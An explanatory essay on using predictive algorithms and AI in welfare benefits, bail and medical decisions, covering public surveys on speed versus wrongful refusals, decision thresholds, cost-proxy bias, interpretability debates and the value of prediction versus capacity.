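The first of their three studies had 987 participants who were representative of American adults in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were receiving benefits. Participants compared public servants, who took eight weeks, with 36 versions of an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. For each version, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The second study asked 1,462 people in Britain similar questions about Universal Credit,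 the main British benefit for people on low incomes, but with public servants taking four weeks.

In the American study, getting a decision a week faster raised people's preference for the AI as much as a 2.4-percentage-point increase in wrongful refusals lowered it. In the British study, a week offset a 5-point increase. Most people wouldn't necessarily accept that trade, since people in the British study slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was just as fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4.

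The third study described the errors more precisely. It asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems, and told them that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly refused 30% of claims. A system with a "10% higher chance" of wrongful refusal therefore had a rate of 33%, not 40%. On this relative scale, participants would accept about a 0.2% increase in wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in waiting time.

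That implies much less tolerance of errors than the earlier figures seem to. A working week is 12.5% of 40 days, so people would accept a 2.5% relative increase in wrongful refusals to shorten the wait by a week. On a starting rate of 30%, that is only about 0.75 of a percentage point, or 7 or 8 more wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims. An increase of 2.4 points would mean 24 more, and 5 points would mean 50 more.

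The wording may account for some of this. The first study described errors only as some percentage more than public servants made. If participants took "5% more" to mean one-twentieth more, then with an error rate of around 30%, their 2.4% also comes to about 0.7 of a percentage point, and the two American studies would agree almost exactly. A government that read the 2.4% as percentage points could then make more than three times as many extra wrongful refusals as people had meant to accept.

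### Claimants and everyone else

People receiving benefits were less keen on the AI than other people. Their answers on the 100-point scale, averaged across all the combinations of speed and error, were 5.9 points lower in the American study and 5.7 points lower in the British one. These modest differences wouldn't show in a national average, because most people aren't claimants.

In the third study, when both options were AI systems, claimants gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed only about half as much weight. This suggests that claimants object for some reason other than that they would suffer from the errors. Dong and colleagues think claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the studies didn't identify them. Claimants might, for example, value being able to explain their circumstances to a person.

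Some participants in each study were asked to answer as they thought the other group would. In the first study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. In the British study, non-claimants earned three pence for each answer within five points of the claimants' real average, but still overestimated that average by 4.2 points. Claimants in the British study did better, and their guesses about non-claimants were not detectably wrong.

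Non-claimants who had received other benefits, knew claimants, or expected to claim soon were also not clearly better than other non-claimants at guessing what claimants wanted. Officials who think they can speak for the people they serve may therefore be mistaken.

Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the first study, and in the third they underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. The British result is the best evidence for an asymmetry, because that study had similar numbers of both groups, paid participants for correct guesses, and tested a prediction registered in advance.

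### Efficiency and control

People may accept faster decisions but still feel they have lost something besides accuracy. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain. Each read three descriptions of how the government might handle tax, welfare benefits and bail risk assessments. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it and listed the benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also named a risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people would find its decisions hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

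Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but made people feel they had less control over government decisions. When the description also named a risk, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

The pattern was similar for tax, welfare and bail, so these results don't suggest that people worry about control only when liberty is at stake. The survey didn't vary accuracy, so it can't show how many errors people would accept in exchange for more control. It also listed risks of AI but not the corresponding weaknesses of officials, who can be inconsistent and hard to challenge too.

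The finding about challenging decisions seems to conflict with the British welfare study, where Dong and colleagues told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it made no detectable difference to how they balanced speed against errors. Perhaps most people already assume they can appeal a refusal, so a promise of appeal adds little, but learning that they can't effectively challenge a decision would shock them.

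## Should accuracy count for more in some domains than in others?

Surveys can show how much weight people give to accuracy, but not how much it deserves. Someone who wants the most accurate AI for a stroke and a less accurate one for a parole hearing needs a reason to treat the two differently. Errors may do more harm in one field than in the other, or one field may lack clear facts for predictions to match. Courts and agencies may owe people explanations that hospitals don't, and in some kinds of work better predictions may do little good. These differences are real, but they often separate cases within medicine, courts or welfare rather than one field from another.

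### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an official has to decide whether to act on a suspicion that someone has a disease, has committed fraud or is guilty of a crime. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a false negative (a miss). If correct decisions cost nothing, then on average

cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

cost of not acting = p × M

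Acting is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the official should act only if

p > F / (F + M)

If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The table compares this with the thresholds for some other decisions. For scans and benefits, it uses the invented figures for the harm of each error from the example of the two algorithms.

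| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a woman back for a second scan | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Any decision that treats both errors as equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Stop a claimant's benefits for fraud | 5 | 1 | 83.3% |
| Punish someone for a crime | 10 | 1 | 90.9% |

Courts and hospitals both benefit from better estimates of p, even though some errors do more harm than others. A court should let many guilty people go to avoid punishing a few innocent ones. Similarly, a doctor is right to call back every woman with a 5% chance of cancer, although most of them don't have it. This difference in harm is a reason to weigh errors differently in every field, but it doesn't make accuracy less important in courts.

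How useful a more accurate score is depends on the threshold for acting on it. Suppose a court's risk score never puts anyone above 60%. If the threshold is 91%, the court should not act against anyone based on that score, and a better score whose highest estimates reached 75% would not change any decisions. In a clinic with a threshold of 5%, a better score could spare many patients a test by showing that their risk is 2% rather than 8%. Jail before trial is not a punishment, so its threshold may be well below 91%, but someone still has to set it.

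Some people reject this calculation for punishment because the state itself does the wrong when a court jails an innocent person, whereas a crime by someone it released is another person's doing. That is a good argument for making F large compared with M. But if F were infinitely large, the threshold would be 100% and no court could punish anyone, so any society that punishes people has accepted some risk of punishing the innocent.

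### Who chooses the threshold?

The threshold rule is a version of what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, which holds that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Rudner applied this reasoning to science in 1953, when he argued that we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier steps in research, such as classifying ambiguous samples.

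In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz describe a similar view as standard in the philosophy of machine learning, namely that designers face trade-offs from the start and need moral or social values to settle them. They think this goes too far. They argue that once a model's setting and purpose are clear, the choice between an accurate model and an understandable one can have a purely technical answer, because either some model offers both or one option is plainly better. This argument seems most promising where people already agree on the purpose, but in a bail court much of the disagreement is about the purpose itself.

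Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others, so they don't need to accept or reject anything themselves. Risk scores seem well suited to this, since statisticians can supply p while a legislature or a hospital chooses F and M in public.

That division of labour is useful only if p is right. Wang and colleagues report that the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool the Dane County judge used, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A defendant there whose score suggests a 30% risk might have a risk of only a few percent, so a threshold that looks cautious would jail far too many people.

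### Is there a fact to be right about?

When a radiologist looks at a scan, the tumour is either there or not, whatever she decides to do. A claimant's entitlement to a benefit is also a fact, though partly a legal one, because it depends on both her circumstances and the rules. But nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will commit a crime next month, and the judge's decision may affect whether that happens. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend.

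This difference makes accuracy especially important in some welfare decisions. A claimant who meets the conditions has a right to the money, and being right in most other cases does not justify denying her. Wang and colleagues distinguish software that applies an existing eligibility rule from software that creates a rule by predicting behaviour. An official can check decisions by the first kind against the law one case at a time, and Robodebt's averaging failed that check.

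Crime forecasts can still be good or bad, but only across a group of similar cases. If a judge detains 100 people who each have an accurate 30% risk score, 70 of them would not have committed a crime, and the judge can't say that the score was right about any particular person.

Courts also record arrests rather than crimes. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a tool can predict arrests well even if it predicts crimes badly, and its errors will mostly affect the people who live in those neighbourhoods.

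### Spending in place of sickness

Medicine has the same problem. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that predicts medical costs to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered the others in the top 45% for it.

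The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help.

The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would have raised this share to 46.5%.

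Cost had looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy. A hospital that compared tools by how well they predicted costs would have seen no sign of a problem, and might have picked the most harmful one. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions for developers to answer before they build anything. The questions draw on the methods social scientists use to check that a test measures what it is supposed to.

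Medical outcomes aren't always easy to predict, either. Epic, a large American health technology company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic claimed that the tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time, but a 2021 study found that it did so only 63% of the time. Green and Chen's bail algorithm scored 66% on the same kind of measure.

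This problem is easier to detect in medicine than in criminal justice. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose it because the hospital also held diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which record illness regardless of how much was spent on treating it. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that the police never discovered.

### Does it matter why, if it works?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends medical AI that nobody can explain by comparing it to aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. London argues that patients care more that something works than that their doctor knows how it works. A less accurate tool puts their health at risk, so he calls a blanket preference for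 simpler tools a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm assurance that patients gain something in return.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that preferring accuracy to interpretability can also be lethal. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it, and they cite research suggesting that people more often reject good advice from a system they can't understand.

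In an invented example, doctors alone are right 75% of the time. An unexplained AI is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 60% of cases. An AI they understand is right 86% of the time, and they follow it in 90% of cases. If they choose at random which advice to follow, they are right in 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 75 = 84% of cases with the unexplained AI and 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 75 = 84.9% with the one they understand, so the less accurate AI leads to slightly more correct decisions. If doctors followed both equally often, the more accurate AI would be better.

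London and his critics therefore disagree less about values than about how doctors behave. Both sides would judge an AI by what happens to patients, and both object to a blanket rule. The evidence on behaviour gives Hatherley and colleagues only limited support. In most of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people agree with an AI more often even when it was wrong. And within two years, the radiologists who used a tool to find blood clots were rejecting few of its flags, so doctors don't always need an explanation before they follow an AI.

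Hatherley and colleagues also argue that even if doctors' preference for understandable tools is a prejudice, designers may have to accommodate it, because a tool that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. This is sensible advice for designers, but hospitals could instead try to change doctors' minds with better evidence.

People accepted aspirin because patients' pain went away, which suggests that the evidence here should also be benefits to patients. High accuracy on old scans doesn't show such benefits, and in 2023 Hatherley and colleagues could fairly say that evidence of them was lacking. The Swedish screening trial has since supplied some evidence, though it doesn't yet show that fewer women die.

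A court that insists on an explanation may give up very little accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that understandable models often perform as well as complex ones, especially where the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of convictions. Courts mostly have data of this kind. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple model that used two facts about each defendant predicted about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

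### What courts and agencies owe people

London's argument is harder to apply to a court, because a defendant can object to an unexplained decision even if it turns out to be right. Wang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that algorithms are now a way of governing people, and that power over people is legitimate only if they can find out how those in charge are using it. A defendant can't choose a different court, whereas doctors usually advise patients, who can refuse treatment or ask someone else.

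Explanations also let people correct mistakes. COMPAS has produced wrong scores because of errors in criminal records, and Wang and colleagues report that defendants have no way to challenge the information it uses. They also describe a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data. Some parents faced debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, and the scandal eventually brought down the government.

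*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) sets a more demanding standard. Whoever supplies a decision tool must justify it in a way that convinces the people they are dealing with, and must actively look for objections. COMPAS fails this standard because it hides assumptions that people have good reason to criticise. In a court, the supplier would have to convince defendants as well as the judge who uses the tool.

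The best reply is that an inaccurate procedure is also unjust. Suppose a court would needlessly jail 30 people using a tool that can provide explanations, and 20 using one that can't. Choosing the first tool would mean needlessly jailing ten more people, and it isn't obvious that the explanations would justify that. Wang and colleagues themselves count inaccuracy as a form of unfairness, since it puts defendants who pose the same risk into very different risk groups.

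This reply is right that accuracy is part of justice, but it assumes that explanations don't affect the number of errors. For example, two systems might each assess 1,000 honest claimants. The first is more accurate and wrongly refuses 40, none of whom can work out what went wrong. The second wrongly refuses 60 but tells them why, and 30 of them appeal and win. That leaves 30 wrongful refusals, fewer than the first system's 40, although the 30 who won had to wait for their money. Claimants can often correct an agency because they know facts about their own lives that it doesn't, whereas patients can rarely correct a radiologist's reading of their brain scan.

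An agency also owes more than a description of how its system works. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how someone reached a judgement from a justification of why it is a good one. An official could have explained Robodebt's averaging in a single sentence but could not have justified it, because the law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight.

Some accurate predictions are bad justifications for a decision. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that in many fields, adding information about people's choices to information about their circumstances hardly improves a model's predictions. A doctor can use a patient's age or address without insulting her, since the aim is to help her. But a court that jails a man partly because people from his neighbourhood are often arrested is punishing him for something he didn't do. Leaving such facts out may make predictions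 somewhat less accurate, and a court can have good reason to accept that where a hospital would not.

### A driving licence in West Dakota

Wang and colleagues imagine an American state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Anyone who passes the driving test gets a licence if a model predicts they are unlikely to have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them.

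At first it works. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so poorer teenagers get fewer licences. Some families move house to improve their children's scores. Those who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail can't find out why and so can't appeal effectively.

Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimization* for this kind of system, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to decide how to treat them. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, the child-protection tool in Allegheny County and the tool that predicts medical costs. They found at least some evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

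| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra teaching won't keep him |
| The data don't measure what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The tool meets people unlike those in its data | Lenders only know whether people they lent to repaid |
| Much of life is unpredictable | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment |
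| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If one group is arrested more often, a score that is right about both groups' risks will usually give them different false positive rates |
| People can't contest the result | Defendants can't correct the records behind a COMPAS score |
| People change their behaviour | A proposed score for kidney transplants would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys |

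In a draft of the paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that predictive optimization is illegitimate unless developers can show otherwise. In the published abstract, they claim only that it fails on its own terms, because it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

Human decisions have many of these flaws too. A judge who jails someone because he might flee is also predicting the future, usually from less data, and a minimum driving age is a crude prediction that keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. But the age limit has some advantages, because everyone knows when they will qualify and nobody can get around it by moving house.

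The flaws also don't prove that a particular tool does no good. The Colorado child-welfare score has several of them, yet it seems to have helped children. The trial behind that finding also suggests that Wang and colleagues' main demand, that developers justify a tool first, is practical.

They also explain why a decision needs more justification when a public body makes it, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Bail decisions meet all four conditions. A diagnosis can be just as serious, but patients can often get a second opinion and usually want the treatment. Welfare decisions can involve both burdens and opportunities, because one agency may use a score to offer people training and to investigate them for fraud.

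Accuracy is no less important in a bail court, but a court also needs other things. An accurate score therefore does less to justify jailing someone than to justify offering them a medical scan.

### Better predictions or more help?

Even where nobody objects to prediction, an agency may do more good by spending its money on something else. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare two ways for an agency to reach more of the people who most need help. It can predict more accurately who they are, or employ more staff so that it can see more people.

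Their model has three quantities. The worst-off make up a share β of the population, and the agency can screen a share α, starting with those its predictions rank as worst off. The quality of the predictions is R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that they account for, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The value V of the system is the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves,

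V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Φ₂ gives the share of the population that is both among the worst-off and screened by the agency, when predictions and outcomes have a correlation of √R². Dividing by β gives the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are the worst-off.

| | People screened | Worst-off found | Worst-off missed | Others screened |
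|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 200 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Current predictions (R² = 0.25) | 200 | 87 | 113 | 113 |
| Better predictions (R² = 0.45) | 200 | 109 | 91 | 91 |
| Current predictions, more staff | 400 | 138 | 62 | 262 |

The agency finds 22 more people by raising R² by 0.2 and 51 more by raising capacity by 0.2. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the second gain divided by the first the *prediction-access ratio*, which here is about 2.3. The agency should therefore hire more staff unless that costs more than about 2.3 times as much as improving the predictions.

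For small changes, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off are between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than that group contains. They think most real programmes roughly meet these conditions. Prediction matters most at the two extremes, when the agency goes from no information to a little, and when it removes the last errors with just enough capacity for everyone who needs help.

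The ratio depends on treating a rise of 0.2 in R² as comparable to a rise of 0.2 in capacity, so the costs of each matter a great deal. Screening another 200 people in every 1,000 could be very expensive, and the agency would have to pay for it every year. But the agency may not be able to get the better predictions, however much it spends. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a modern model on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long people would stay unemployed. Its R² was only 0.15, which they describe as typical of social predictions.

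In the German data, about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. An employment office would reach 28% of those long-term cases by screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, and 56% by screening 25%. It would have to screen about 40% to reach three-quarters of them. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, it would see 400 to find about 113 of the 150 who need help most.

The researchers also tried a model simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. It reached 1% to 8% less of the high-risk group, depending on how many people the office screened, and the office could make up the difference by screening a few more. So an agency that wants to explain its decisions can sometimes use a simple model without making more errors, if its staff have time to screen more people.

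All of this assumes that screening someone unnecessarily does no harm and that the help offered works. The first assumption is reasonable for career advice, but not for a fraud investigation. Suppose the 200 people in the table are fraudsters, and that a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm as 5, as before. The total harm is 113 + 5 × 113 = 678 with the current predictions and 546 with the better ones. Doubling the number of investigations raises it to 62 + 5 × 262 = 1,372.

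An agency that offers help can therefore make up for weak predictions by helping more people. An agency that imposes burdens can't do this, so it needs more accurate predictions, and they may have to be very accurate before it should act at all. In this example, investigating nobody would lead to a loss of just 200, which is less than the loss from using even the better predictions to pick 200 people.
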